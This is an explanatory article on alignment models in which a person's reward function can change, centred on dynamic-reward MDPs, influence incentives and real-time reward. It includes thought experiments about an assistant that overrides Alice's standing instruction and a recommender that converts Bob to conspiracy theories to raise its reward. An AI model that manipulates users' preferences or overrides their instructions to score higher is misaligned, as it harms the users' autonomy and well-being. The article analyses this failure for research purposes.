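# Dynamic-reward MDPs and other models in which a person's reward function can change

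## What does a standard decision process assume about what a person wants?

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want them to, usually represent a person's wants with a single reward function, a rule that assigns a number to everything that might happen. They then train a system to collect as much reward as it can. This standard model assumes that the function stays fixed for as long as the system runs, whatever happens to the person in the meantime. Models of changing reward functions drop this assumption. In them, an AI system makes decisions for a person whose wants can shift over time, sometimes because of what the system does.

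### The Markov decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which was developed in operations research in the 1950s. It now underlies reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn reward. An MDP has four parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

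Suppose an assistant arranges one person's dinner on three evenings. There are two states: the fridge is full or it is empty. When the fridge is empty, the assistant can order a takeaway, which the person values at 2 and which leaves the fridge empty. It can instead order groceries, which arrive too late for dinner and so are worth 0 that evening, but fill the fridge. When the fridge is full, the assistant can cook, which the person values at 5. Half the time the leftovers are enough for another dinner, so the fridge stays full, and half the time it ends up empty.

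A policy is a rule that gives the assistant's action in each situation. A trajectory is the full record of one run, here the states and actions over the three evenings. The horizon, H, is the number of time steps over which reward counts, so H is 3. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards,

E[R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …], with H terms in the sum,

where the expectation averages over all the trajectories that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. Starting from an empty fridge, three takeaways give 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Groceries on the first evening give 0, then 5 for a cooked dinner, then an even chance of cooking again (5) or ordering in (2), which averages 3.5. That comes to 8.5, so the assistant buys groceries. With a horizon of one evening it would order the takeaway, because 2 beats 0.

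The numbers 0, 2 and 5 are fixed in the calculation. The assistant can change what is in the fridge, but no number of takeaways in a row can change the 2 to a 4.

### Where the reward function comes from

In a board game, the designer can take the reward from the rules. No rulebook specifies what a person wants for dinner, so researchers use reward learning, which means inferring a reward function from a person's choices, ratings or other feedback. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs from an AI model, and developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, then train the model to score well on it.

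Any such inference needs an assumption about how wants turn into choices. If people always picked what they liked best, a single pizza order would settle the matter. The usual assumption is milder and goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality: the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × reward), so better options win more often but not always. The number β is the rationality parameter. At zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows towards infinity the person always takes the best option, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out. With only two options the rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, a name that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces to a statistics paper of 1952:

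P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (R(A) − R(B)))).

Suppose a person picks soup over pizza on eight evenings out of ten. If β is 1, the reward difference that best fits these choices is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.39 in favour of soup. If β is 2, the difference is about 0.69. The choices determine only the difference between the two rewards, and only for a given β.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from both theory and experiments, that setting β too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. To see why in the dinner example, suppose the assistant initially thinks it equally likely that pizza is worth one unit more than soup or one unit less, and then sees the person order pizza once. The odds that the person prefers pizza rise to about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1, but to about 148 to 1 at β = 5, where the assistant treats an order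 from one tired evening as near proof of a preference.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a principled justification for the formula. It starts from a person who settles for any way of choosing whose expected reward is within some margin of the best. If the modeller assumes nothing else about how the person chooses (technically, takes the distribution with the highest entropy), the Boltzmann rule follows, and a wider margin means a lower β. The objection is that real people depart from their own interests in systematic ways. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call the model "clearly wrong" because people have biases and lack full information when they give feedback. In one of their examples, a reward learner may infer from a weak chess player's moves that the player wants to lose.

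Researchers have relaxed parts of the model, but so far they have mostly kept the reward function fixed. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets β vary so that comparisons which probably reflect a bias can count for less, but the target is still a single true reward function. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) goes further and models people who are still learning what they like, so their estimate of their own reward changes from step to step. But it requires their total error over T steps to grow more slowly than T, so their average error shrinks towards zero and they converge on a true reward function that existed from the start.

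### Three assumptions, and Alice

The standard approach therefore rests on three assumptions about the person:

1. There is one reward function.
2. It does not change.
3. The AI's actions cannot change it.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the example of Alice, a hypothetical user. She has health problems, and she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

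Alice's original request conflicts with the first assumption because she is asking the assistant to overrule something she expects to want later. A single reward function can assign only one value to the fast-food order. If the order is good for her, the earlier instruction was a mistake, and if it is bad, the later request is a lapse that the learner should treat as noise. Alice may also have conflicting preferences on the same evening. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on psychology and economics to argue that people act under several layers of preference at once, from momentary urges down to practical goals, commitments about who they are, and abstract values. A single number per outcome cannot represent a conflict between these layers.

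The second assumption can produce a wrong estimate when a person's choices change over time. Suppose that around the time of her first request Alice picks soup over pizza nine times in ten, and that some months later she picks pizza nine times in ten. With β at 1, the early choices imply that her reward for soup is about 2.2 higher than her reward for pizza, and the later choices imply the reverse. A learner that pools equal numbers of both estimates a difference of zero, which would mean that Alice is indifferent between the two, though she never was. The designer could discard the old choices and fit only the recent ones. That gives a clear answer, but only because the designer has already decided that Alice's later preferences take priority over her earlier ones.

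How badly the second assumption fails depends on what one measures and for how long. Kanwal and Tran cite findings that hunger and arousal change how impatient people are and how they judge risk, and that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. They also describe abstract values, such as security or benevolence, as fairly persistent. A fixed reward function may be close enough for an assistant that answers one question about tax law, but it probably isn't for one that handles somebody's meals for a year.

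The third assumption is that the learner can't cause a person's wants to change. Even a learner that kept careful track of dates would make this assumption about Alice's change of mind. Carroll and colleagues continue the story to show what it leaves out. Alice's assistant has been trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and during training, soothing her worries about health led to higher satisfaction than constantly encouraging good habits. The best policy by that measure is to ignore her first request and support the fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, yet the Alice who made the first request might be horrified by the outcome and call it manipulation.

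An MDP with a fixed reward function has no term for a change in Alice's opinions, so a designer who checked the equations would find no reason for the assistant to try to influence them. But her opinions can change in practice, and a system trained on her actual reactions can learn this even if nobody modelled it. The story is a thought experiment and is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that designers could not foresee the problem using the usual model.

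### An older argument in economics

Economists were arguing about this long before AI researchers were. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, took his epigraph from the passage in the *Odyssey* where the hero asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Alice's first request is nearly the same. Strotz attributed such conflicts to the way people discount the future rather than to unexpected changes of taste. Shefrin (2025) notes that when economists today speak of changing utility functions (their counterpart of reward functions), they typically still mean that people appear to change their minds over time.

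Carl Christian von Weizsäcker first asked in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971) how anyone can judge whether an economy serves people well if it also shapes what they prefer. He proved that some judgements remain possible in a world with two goods, and *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005) extended the result to any number of goods. The result depends on preferences being "adaptive", meaning that people rate what they have more highly, compared with the alternatives, than they would if they were used to something else. For example, years in the country make country life look better against town life. Von Weizsäcker considers paths along which each moment is at least as good as the recent past, judged by the tastes of that moment. With adaptive preferences, and under some further conditions, such a path never returns to its starting point, so he can rank one bundle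 of goods above another if a path of improvements leads from the second to the first. If people instead tire of whatever they have, a series of steps that each feel like progress can bring them back to where they began. In his basic one-person model, tastes follow the person's own past consumption. The problem is harder when an assistant chooses the path with the resulting tastes in mind.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, took the opposite side. They proposed that economists treat tastes like the Rocky Mountains, as lasting and the same for everyone. Their best example is music. People who hear good music tend to want more of it, which Stigler and Becker explain without a change in taste. They argue that people value the appreciation of music, which they produce from listening time and skill. Listening builds skill, so an hour of it yields more appreciation,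 and people consume more appreciation with the same utility function as before. Heroin use instead reduces a person's capacity for euphoria. A user whose demand for euphoria falls little as it becomes harder to produce then takes more of the drug but gets less euphoria.

Stigler and Becker admitted that their thesis could not be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. They had a point, since an economist who answers "tastes changed" tends to stop looking for a cause. They could describe Alice as having a constant taste for both health and pleasure, with a change in how much pleasure she must give up for health, perhaps after weeks of dull salads. It is hard to see what evidence would rule this out, because one can always posit another hidden stock of skill or habit. But her request that the assistant refuse her fits this account badly. A person with stable tastes,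 consistent discounting and accurate foresight gains nothing by losing an option, since she would only take it when it was best.

For an AI trained on people's reactions, the dispute may matter less than it did for economists. Alice rates the same dinner differently in March and September, whether her tastes changed or only her stock of habits did, and the assistant can affect which rating it gets. Carroll and colleagues accept that modelling changing tastes risks needless complexity, but they consider AI systems' influence on people too important to leave out.

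Researchers have dropped the three assumptions in different combinations, which gives several families of models:

- A dynamic-reward MDP has a separate reward function for each preference state (whatever in the person at a given time fixes how they evaluate outcomes), and the AI's actions can move the person from one preference state to another.
- Non-stationary MDPs let the reward change with the clock, multi-objective MDPs carry several reward functions side by side, and models of time-inconsistent planning let the weight on a future reward shift as its date comes closer.
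- Influence diagrams are graphs of what affects what, from which a researcher can work out whether an AI would score differently if it could set a person's preferences itself.
- Partially observable MDPs (POMDPs) cover an AI that cannot see the person's preferences and has to act on probabilities, and assistance games are games in which the person and the AI share a reward function that only the person knows.
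- In models of mutual adaptation, the person also learns about the AI and adjusts to it.

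## What is a dynamic-reward MDP?

In a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), the dinner assistant can change both what is in the fridge and the score of 2 that the person gives a takeaway. Carroll and colleagues presented the model at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

### The five parts

A DR-MDP consists of:

- S, the set of external states, such as a full or an empty fridge.
- Θ, the set of preference states. A single preference state is written θ.
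- A, the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the next external state is s′ and the next preference state is θ′, given the present ones and the AI's action.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a reward function for each θ in Θ.

Suppose the dinner assistant's user has a home-cooking state, in which a takeaway is worth 2, and a takeaway state, in which it is worth 4. Ordering a takeaway leaves the fridge empty and, with some probability, also moves the user from the home-cooking state to the takeaway state. A single transition function covers both effects because the outside world and the user's preferences can affect each other.

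Carroll and colleagues give a more detailed case based on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, played by a person and a robot. The person can carry onions to the pots or plates of finished soup to the counter, and they come to enjoy whichever job they do. The parameter θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the person's enjoyment that comes from onions, and the rest comes from plates. Each onion they deliver moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. Someone who enjoys only plates starts at 0 and reaches 0.5 after one onion, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. The robot cannot set θ directly, but it can block the way to the plates. The person also cares about the team's score, so they carry onions instead and grow to like it.

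An ordinary MDP is a DR-MDP with only one preference state. With two or more, R_θ can score a moment using a preference state θ other than the one the person is in at the time. On an evening when the dinner user is in the takeaway state, a takeaway scores 4 by their present tastes and 2 by their former ones, and the model keeps both numbers. People also judge situations by preferences other than the ones they would have in them. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person whom nobody is manipulating can object strongly to a future in which someone manipulates them and they are happy about it. Alice's first request expressed the same kind of judgment.

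The five parts give each event several scores but don't determine which one the AI should maximize. So the designer also has to add an objective, a rule that turns a whole trajectory into one number.

### Why "cognitive state" and not "preference"

Carroll and colleagues call θ the person's "cognitive state". It covers anything in the person that affects how they evaluate an event, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. They define the person's reward function in state θ as whatever the best available reward learning method would produce if someone used it to learn how the person would currently evaluate every possible transition. They chose a term as broad as "cognitive state" because existing methods do not separate preferences from everything else that affects people's feedback. For example, if someone eats a donut after saying that they wouldn't want one, the learned reward function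 may show a preference for donuts. Carroll and colleagues thought that calling such things "instantaneous preferences" would be more disingenuous than using a neutral term.

By this definition, reward functions clearly change. If researchers run the same method on the same person at two times far enough apart, the results will almost certainly differ. Carroll and colleagues give 80 years as an extreme case, but much shorter gaps may be enough. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses participants whose moral preferences were unstable over time, in some cases because they were still learning what they preferred as they made decisions.

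A designer has to work with reward functions that at least appear to change, even if the apparent changes are errors in measuring one true reward function for each person. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists, but they mainly argue that it would not help a designer if it did. To recover it from ordinary feedback, a reward learner would need an accurate model of how people's biases distort what they say and do, which nobody has. The alternative is to collect feedback from people who are fully informed and free of bias, but no such people exist.

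This is a reasonable answer to the critic, but it makes Θ depend on the measurement method as well as the person. A method that could separate hunger from taste would yield fewer preference states for the same diner. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and their model leaves open what should count as a reward change, including whether a change of belief should.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

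Their main example concerns a man called Bob. At each step an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. There is only one external state, so it can be ignored. Bob has two preference states, natural and influenced, and he starts in the natural one. If the system shows him conspiracy content, he is in the influenced state at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is in the natural state at the next step, whichever state he was in before. Nothing is left to chance. The two reward functions are:

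| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob assigns a reward of −100 to conspiracy content whenever the system shows it, even when he would already be a conspiracy theorist and would welcome it. Influenced Bob assigns −100 to inaction whenever the system does nothing, even when he would have lost interest in conspiracies.

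Suppose the horizon is three steps. If the system always shows the content, Bob is natural at the first step and influenced at the second and third. Natural Bob's score for this policy is −100 − 100 − 100 = −300, which includes the two steps after he has changed. Influenced Bob's score is 300, which includes the first step, before Bob was influenced. If the system always does nothing, natural Bob's score is 30 and influenced Bob's is −300.

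Mixed policies are no better as a compromise. Only the number of times that the system shows the content matters to either score:

| Times shown in three steps | Natural Bob's score | Influenced Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 |

Each extra showing lowers natural Bob's score by 110 and raises influenced Bob's by 200. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because the expected scores depend only on the expected number of showings.

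### Normative ambiguity

A policy is optimal with respect to a preference state θ if it maximizes the expected sum of rewards, as in an ordinary MDP, with R_θ scoring every step even if the person's preference state changes. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every preference state that can occur. Bob's case is ambiguous because "always do nothing" is the only optimal policy with respect to the natural state, while "always show" is the only one with respect to the influenced state.

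Reward functions can differ without causing ambiguity. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in one preference state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and in the other scores them at 25 and 20. The case is unambiguous because inaction is the best choice in both states. Bob's case would also be unambiguous if influenced Bob gave −100 to both actions. Influenced Bob would then be indifferent between all policies, and "always do nothing" would be optimal with respect to both states.

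The definition doesn't require comparing one Bob's scores with the other's. If influenced Bob's scores were a thousand times larger, each Bob would still have the same best policy, and the case would be just as ambiguous. This is an advantage, because philosophers and economists dispute whether anyone can meaningfully compare the satisfaction of a person's earlier and later selves. A designer who adds scores from different preference states has to assume that such comparisons are meaningful.

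Ambiguity also covers mild disagreements. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to take up either career or do nothing. Taylor would think either career the best choice after taking it up, but while undecided would be equally happy with both. The case is ambiguous because no policy is best by the standards of all three versions of Taylor, though all three would consider staying undecided the worst outcome.

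Most readers probably agree with natural Bob that the system should leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues test this intuition with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which makes her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Tired Diana gives 10 to inaction and −100 to a nudge, while energized Diana gives −100 to inaction and 100 to a nudge. But many people who side with natural Bob will side with energized Diana, who corresponds to influenced Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the structure of a DR-MDP alone may not be enough to identify the right behaviour.

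One could object that the model of Bob is incomplete because it omits the fact that conspiracy theories mislead people and exercise doesn't. Carroll and colleagues grant that their argument partly relies on such omissions, but they doubt that designers could ever collect everything relevant from people, especially in the form of rewards. The missing fact is easy to add for Bob and Diana, but adding all the relevant facts would be much harder for a social media feed that might affect a person's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once.

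### Inaction, influence and incentives

To tell whether the AI influenced Bob, we have to know how he would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI always has the option of doing nothing, and their baseline is the inaction policy, which always takes that option. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over sequences of preference states (θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H₋₁) under the inaction policy. Bob's preference state stays natural throughout, but other people may change a good deal under this policy. If Alice would have drifted back to fast food without any assistant, that drift is her natural reward evolution.

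A policy influences the person's reward function if it leads to a different distribution over these sequences. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under it influences the reward function. If the objective is natural Bob's total score, there is no influence incentive, because the only optimal policy is inaction. There is an influence incentive if the objective is influenced Bob's total score, because the only optimal policy is then to show him conspiracy theories at every step.

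The word "every" makes the definition strict in one respect. If an objective gives all actions the same score, inaction is one of the optimal policies, so there is no influence incentive, even if the trained system happens to show Bob conspiracy theories all day.

In another respect the definition is broad, because the objective need not involve the person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards only randomness in the AI's behaviour. In Bob's case, the best policy is then to show the content with probability one half at each step. Bob would be natural at both the second and third steps only a quarter of the time, whereas under inaction he always would be. The objective therefore creates an influence incentive, although the change in Bob is only a side effect. Much of the earlier work reserved the word "incentive" for cases in which changing the person helps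 the AI score higher, on the assumption that side effects are usually less harmful. Carroll and colleagues chose the wider definition because that assumption appears to fail in many real settings, citing a simulated recommender system as an example.

Read literally, the definition misses any influence from the AI's last action. The sequence stops at θ_H₋₁, the person's preference state when the AI takes that action. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories only at the last of three steps, he becomes a conspiracy theorist just after the sequence ends, so the change does not count as influence. With a horizon of one step, nothing would count, yet Carroll and colleagues discuss influence at that horizon too. Adding the final preference state, θ_H, to the sequence fixes the problem.

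### What the model takes for granted

In Bob's example, the designer knows both reward functions and exactly how each action affects Bob. A real designer would have to learn these from data, after deciding which facts belong to the preference state and which to the external state. Carroll and colleagues reply that assuming full knowledge makes their conclusion stronger. If it is unclear what the AI should do even when the designer knows everything about Bob's two states, then the difficulty comes from the change in preferences and not from uncertainty about them. The reply supports their main claim that such difficulties exist, which simple examples are enough to show. It is less useful to someone who wants to build an assistant with the model.

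Θ includes only reachable preference states, meaning those with some chance of occurring under at least one policy. Whether a case is ambiguous can therefore depend on what the AI can do. If Bob's system had no conspiracy content to show, influenced Bob would be unreachable, so his scores would not count and the case would no longer be ambiguous.

People sometimes want to be judged by the standards of a better self that they will never become, and some philosophers would give the final word to an ideal observer who is fully informed, impartial and calm. A DR-MDP with only reachable states leaves both out. Carroll and colleagues accept this as a simplification and say that including unreachable states would only require more value judgements. They are right where ambiguity is concerned, since each added state is one more standard by which a policy has to be best. Even if an ideal Bob agreed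 with natural Bob about everything, the case would still be ambiguous as long as influenced Bob remained in the set.

The inaction policy is harder to defend. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a recommender system has to show either news or clickbait. They treat showing news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify certain content have the same problem, and they have variously compared a platform's algorithm with a reverse-chronological feed, other recommender systems, random recommendations and no platform at all. The choice of baseline can change whether an algorithm counts as influencing someone. If Bob's friends constantly post conspiracy theories, a chronological feed might turn him into a conspiracy theorist too. An algorithm with the same effect would count as influencing him relative to no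 platform, but not relative to that feed.

The problem gets worse when the preferences belong to a whole society, a case to which Carroll and colleagues think the model could easily be adapted. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for an AI system's effect on the preferences by which people later judge it. In its example, widespread contact with AI systems may gradually make social norms more accepting of AI agency. Nobody can observe how the same society would have developed without AI. Carroll and colleagues answer that the inaction policy is still useful for theoretical analysis, and that designers should be even more careful about influence when that policy is especially hard to define. This advice is sensible, but it leaves open which baseline designers should use.

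A reward function in a DR-MDP can score the AI's action and the change in the external state, but it cannot score the change from one preference state to another. Natural Bob's −100 is a score for being shown conspiracy theories. If a friend converted him instead while the AI did nothing, natural Bob might object just as much to the change, but his reward function would still give that step 10. Conversely, Diana might wish, even on the couch, to become someone who enjoys exercise, but her reward function can score only her dislike of the nudge.

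Carroll and colleagues concede that the model can represent people's wishes about influence only indirectly, by giving high or low scores to the actions that cause it. They suggest that scoring changes of preference state explicitly might better capture personal autonomy and the difference between legitimate and illegitimate influence. Kanwal and Tran have a similar concern about alignment in general. They argue that if the only standard is whether a system satisfies the preferences people express, one cannot tell a system that respects people's agency from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they want. Carroll and colleagues also mention a possible remedy within the existing definition. If the external state contained enough information to work out θ, a change of preference state would appear as a difference between s and s′, which the reward function could score.

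## Is it enough to put the reward function in the state?

If the external state can hold enough information to work out θ, it can also hold θ itself, and then the DR-MDP seems to reduce to an ordinary MDP. With the enlarged state ṡ = (s, θ), a single reward function R(ṡ, a, ṡ′) can give a takeaway 2 points when the dinner user is in the home-cooking state and 4 when they are in the takeaway state. The function itself never changes, because θ is now one of its changing inputs, as the contents of the fridge already were.

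This is a strong objection. Computer scientists have long worked with factored MDPs, whose states consist of several components, and the standard methods for solving MDPs apply to them. The objection also fits Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, according to which anything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. If Alice's wishes about her assistant meet those conditions, some reward function on some set of states must capture her wishes.

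Philosophers have a similar proposal, the Unchanging Utility Solution. On this view, a person's values stay the same while the ways they can get what they value change. Stigler and Becker explained the growing taste for music in roughly this way. In *Existing Solutions I*, a book chapter, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew rejects the proposal. He argues that often nobody can identify what stays constant, and that the most plausible answer to this difficulty leads to the wrong conclusion in many cases. The MDP version avoids the difficulty of identifying a constant, because a function that takes θ as an input stays the same whatever θ contains. But it stays the same only because the changes are recorded in θ, and the designer still has to decide which numbers the function returns.

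### Whose score goes into the reward function?

Suppose the system shows natural Bob conspiracy content and he becomes influenced Bob. The enlarged MDP must assign this step a single reward, but natural Bob scores it −100 and influenced Bob scores it 100. R(ṡ, a, ṡ′) takes both preference states as inputs, since Bob starts the step in one and ends it in the other.

Most people would probably evaluate each step using the preference state at its start. Showing the content three times then earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing three times earns 30, so the optimal policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the designer instead uses the preference state at the end of each step, showing the content earns 300 and doing nothing still earns 30. Showing the content is then optimal even with a horizon of one step, where it earns 100 and doing nothing earns 10.

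Carroll and colleagues therefore see two ways to read the objection. It may mean that the designer should score each moment by the preferences held at that moment, a rule they call real-time reward. The designer has then taken a contested position on whose preferences count without arguing for it. Otherwise, the objection doesn't specify a scoring rule, and the designer still has to choose one, just as with a DR-MDP that lacks an objective.

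Real-time reward also loses information, because the enlarged MDP keeps only one score for each event. The enlarged MDP omits the −100 that natural Bob assigns to being shown conspiracy theories after his conversion.

The objector can fairly reply that the enlarged MDP lets the designer score the change from θ to θ′, which a DR-MDP doesn't. The designer could subtract 500 points for converting Bob. Three showings would then earn −400, so the system would leave him alone. But someone has to choose that penalty. Natural Bob would probably approve of it, while influenced Bob might want a bonus instead.

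### From an objective to an ordinary MDP

Carroll and colleagues make the choice explicit by means of an objective. A trajectory, ξ, lists (s_t, θ_t, a_t, s_t+1, θ_t+1) for every step t from 0 to H − 1. An objective U(ξ) assigns one number to the whole list, and a policy is optimal with respect to U if it maximizes the expected value E[U(ξ)]. Real-time reward is the objective

U(ξ) = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …, with H terms in the sum.

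Writing θ₀ in every term instead gives an objective that judges the whole run by the preferences the person started with.

Once the designer has chosen an objective, the objector turns out to be right. In their Theorem 2, Carroll and colleagues prove that for any DR-MDP and any U(ξ) there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. They construct it as follows:

1. Each state of the new MDP is the full history so far, (s₀, θ₀, a₀, …, s_t, θ_t).
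2. Each step adds the latest action and the resulting external and preference states to the history, with the same probabilities as in the DR-MDP.
3. The AI earns nothing until the run ends, when it receives U(ξ).

Every run then has the same probability and the same total score in both models, so the same policies come out best. (The published proof pays the score with the last action, before the final preference state occurs. An objective that depends on that state needs the payment one transition later.)

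Over three steps, Bob's new MDP has seven states in which the system must act: one before the first action, two after it and four after the second. Over 30 steps, it has more than a billion. Some objectives need much less memory. Real-time reward needs only the current θ, and an objective based on the starting preferences needs only the current θ and θ₀. Carroll and colleagues leave open which other objectives don't need the full history.

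Some tasks do need a record of the past. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks cannot be captured by any reward function that depends only on the present step. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal under such a reward function, so is any mixture of the two, including one that keeps turning back.

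Theorem 2 answers a question about what MDPs can express, but the designer has to supply U(ξ) before the construction can start. The same three steps work for an objective that protects natural Bob, one that favours influenced Bob, and one that awards a point whenever Bob sees a conspiracy theory. The existence of a matching MDP therefore isn't evidence that an objective is good. Collecting people's ratings of whole histories wouldn't avoid the problem of choosing an objective, because people are in some preference state when they give the ratings.

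The theorem also covers only rules that score one trajectory at a time. Carroll and colleagues consider requiring that Bob's preference states have the same probabilities as they would if the AI did nothing. This requirement applies to the policy as a whole, so a designer can't generally impose it by giving a score at the end of each trajectory.

Even a rule that does score trajectories assumes that any two of them can be compared. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reward functions can encode only goals for which, of any two outcomes, one is better or the two are equally good. If the lives of natural and influenced Bob are incomparable, any choice of U(ξ) will wrongly rank one above the other or treat them as equally good.

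### A case in which both selves lose

Real-time reward can go against the person even when all their preference states agree. Take the example in which a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one preference state, and at 25 and 20 in the other. Call these the low-scoring and high-scoring states. The person starts in the low-scoring state. Influence puts them in the high-scoring state at the next step, and inaction puts them in the low-scoring one. Three of the eight possible sequences over three steps are:

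| Actions | Real-time reward | Low-scoring self's total | High-scoring self's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction, inaction, inaction | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 15 | 75 |
| Influence, influence, influence | 0 + 20 + 20 = 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Influence, influence, inaction | 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 | 5 | 65 |

Influencing the person twice and then stopping has the highest real-time reward of all eight sequences, but both selves rate it 10 points lower than never influencing the person. The conflict grows with the horizon. Over H steps, influencing the person at every step except the last earns 15(H − 1) more real-time reward than never doing so, but each self rates it 5(H − 1) lower.

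The whole gain comes from the high-scoring self's rewards being 20 points higher. In an ordinary MDP with a fixed horizon, adding 20 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy gains the same amount. Here the AI decides how many steps the person spends in the high-scoring state, and so how often it collects the extra 20. If the difference were less than 5 points, inaction would be best.

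This is more troubling because the usual comparisons don't let designers measure the difference. With β at 1, the person would choose inaction over influence about 99.3% of the time in either state, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap of 5 between the two options. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes the same point about tasks whose length can vary, where two reward functions that differ by a constant can have different optimal policies even though the standard model predicts identical preferences for both. More data would not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that several reward functions often fit equally well even with unlimited data. A learner could assign 5 to inaction and 0 to influence in both states and fit the comparisons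 equally well, and real-time reward would then favour inaction.

One could instead conclude that agreement between selves isn't decisive. If the person's life really is better in the high-scoring state, perhaps the AI should move them there even though neither self wants it to. Carroll and colleagues consider this but favor the person's autonomy. They think the person should make the final comparison between selves, and that the reward functions should reflect that comparison in the first place.

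A related tension arises in the philosophy of well-being. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. He argues that a view risks incoherence if it says that preferences determine what is better for a person while desires determine what is good for them. In the numerical example, both selves prefer inaction, but the outcome that scores best at the time it happens requires influencing the person.

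### The defence of moment-by-moment scoring

Defenders of real-time reward can argue that people have well-being at particular times, and that a life goes better the more total well-being it contains. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends concurrentism, the view that a person benefits from getting what they want only at times when they want it and have it. On this view, Natural Bob's wish never to see conspiracy theories would stop counting once he no longer had it. Defenders can also insist that if the numbers in Bob's example are correct, converting him is better, by 100 to 30. Readers who find this repugnant may simply not believe the numbers.

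This defence assumes that well-being adds up over time and that the scores of different selves are comparable. Both assumptions are controversial, and so is the timing of benefits. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (2025) discusses the many cases in which a person gets what they wanted only when they don't want it, so it is unclear when, if ever, they benefit. Carroll and colleagues accept the first assumption for their own objectives but stay neutral on the second. They reply that even someone who accepts both would need learned scores accurate enough to compare across times. The example with the two agreeing selves suggests that such accuracy is hard to achieve.

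The defender might reply that the numbers are wrong, and that if conversion is so bad for natural Bob, his score for the first showing should be low enough to outweigh everything that follows. That score would have to be below −170 for a horizon of three steps and below −800 for ten. Carroll and colleagues object that this amounts to strategic voting, and that influenced Bob could vote strategically too.

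Suppose natural Bob lowers his score for being shown the content to −200. Over three steps, always showing it now gives a total of 0, which is less than the 30 from inaction. Influenced Bob then raises his own score for the content from 100 to 120, which increases the total for always showing it to 40, more than inaction gives. If natural Bob then lowers his score to −220, that total falls to 20 and inaction wins again. Whichever Bob is losing can always make his score more extreme, so the scores never settle.

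Capping the scores would end the contest between the two Bobs, but the system would then favour whichever Bob it meets first. Suppose each Bob gives the maximum score to his favourite action and the minimum to the other. A system that starts with natural Bob can earn the maximum at every step by doing nothing, and one that starts with influenced Bob can earn it by always showing the content.

Natural Bob does not need to exaggerate anyway, because his total in the DR-MDP already falls with every additional showing. Real-time reward counts his −100 only for the showing that converts him and ignores his scores for all the later ones. Inflating the first score is an indirect way to count those later scores.

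### Can one rule handle both Bob and Diana?

Carroll and colleagues use the case of Diana and her AI trainer to argue that no alternative to real-time reward works everywhere either. Her DR-MDP has the same numbers as Bob's, so a rule that depends only on the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike. If the AI ought to side with natural Bob but with energized Diana, the right behaviour is unidentifiable from that structure, and the rule will be wrong about one of them.

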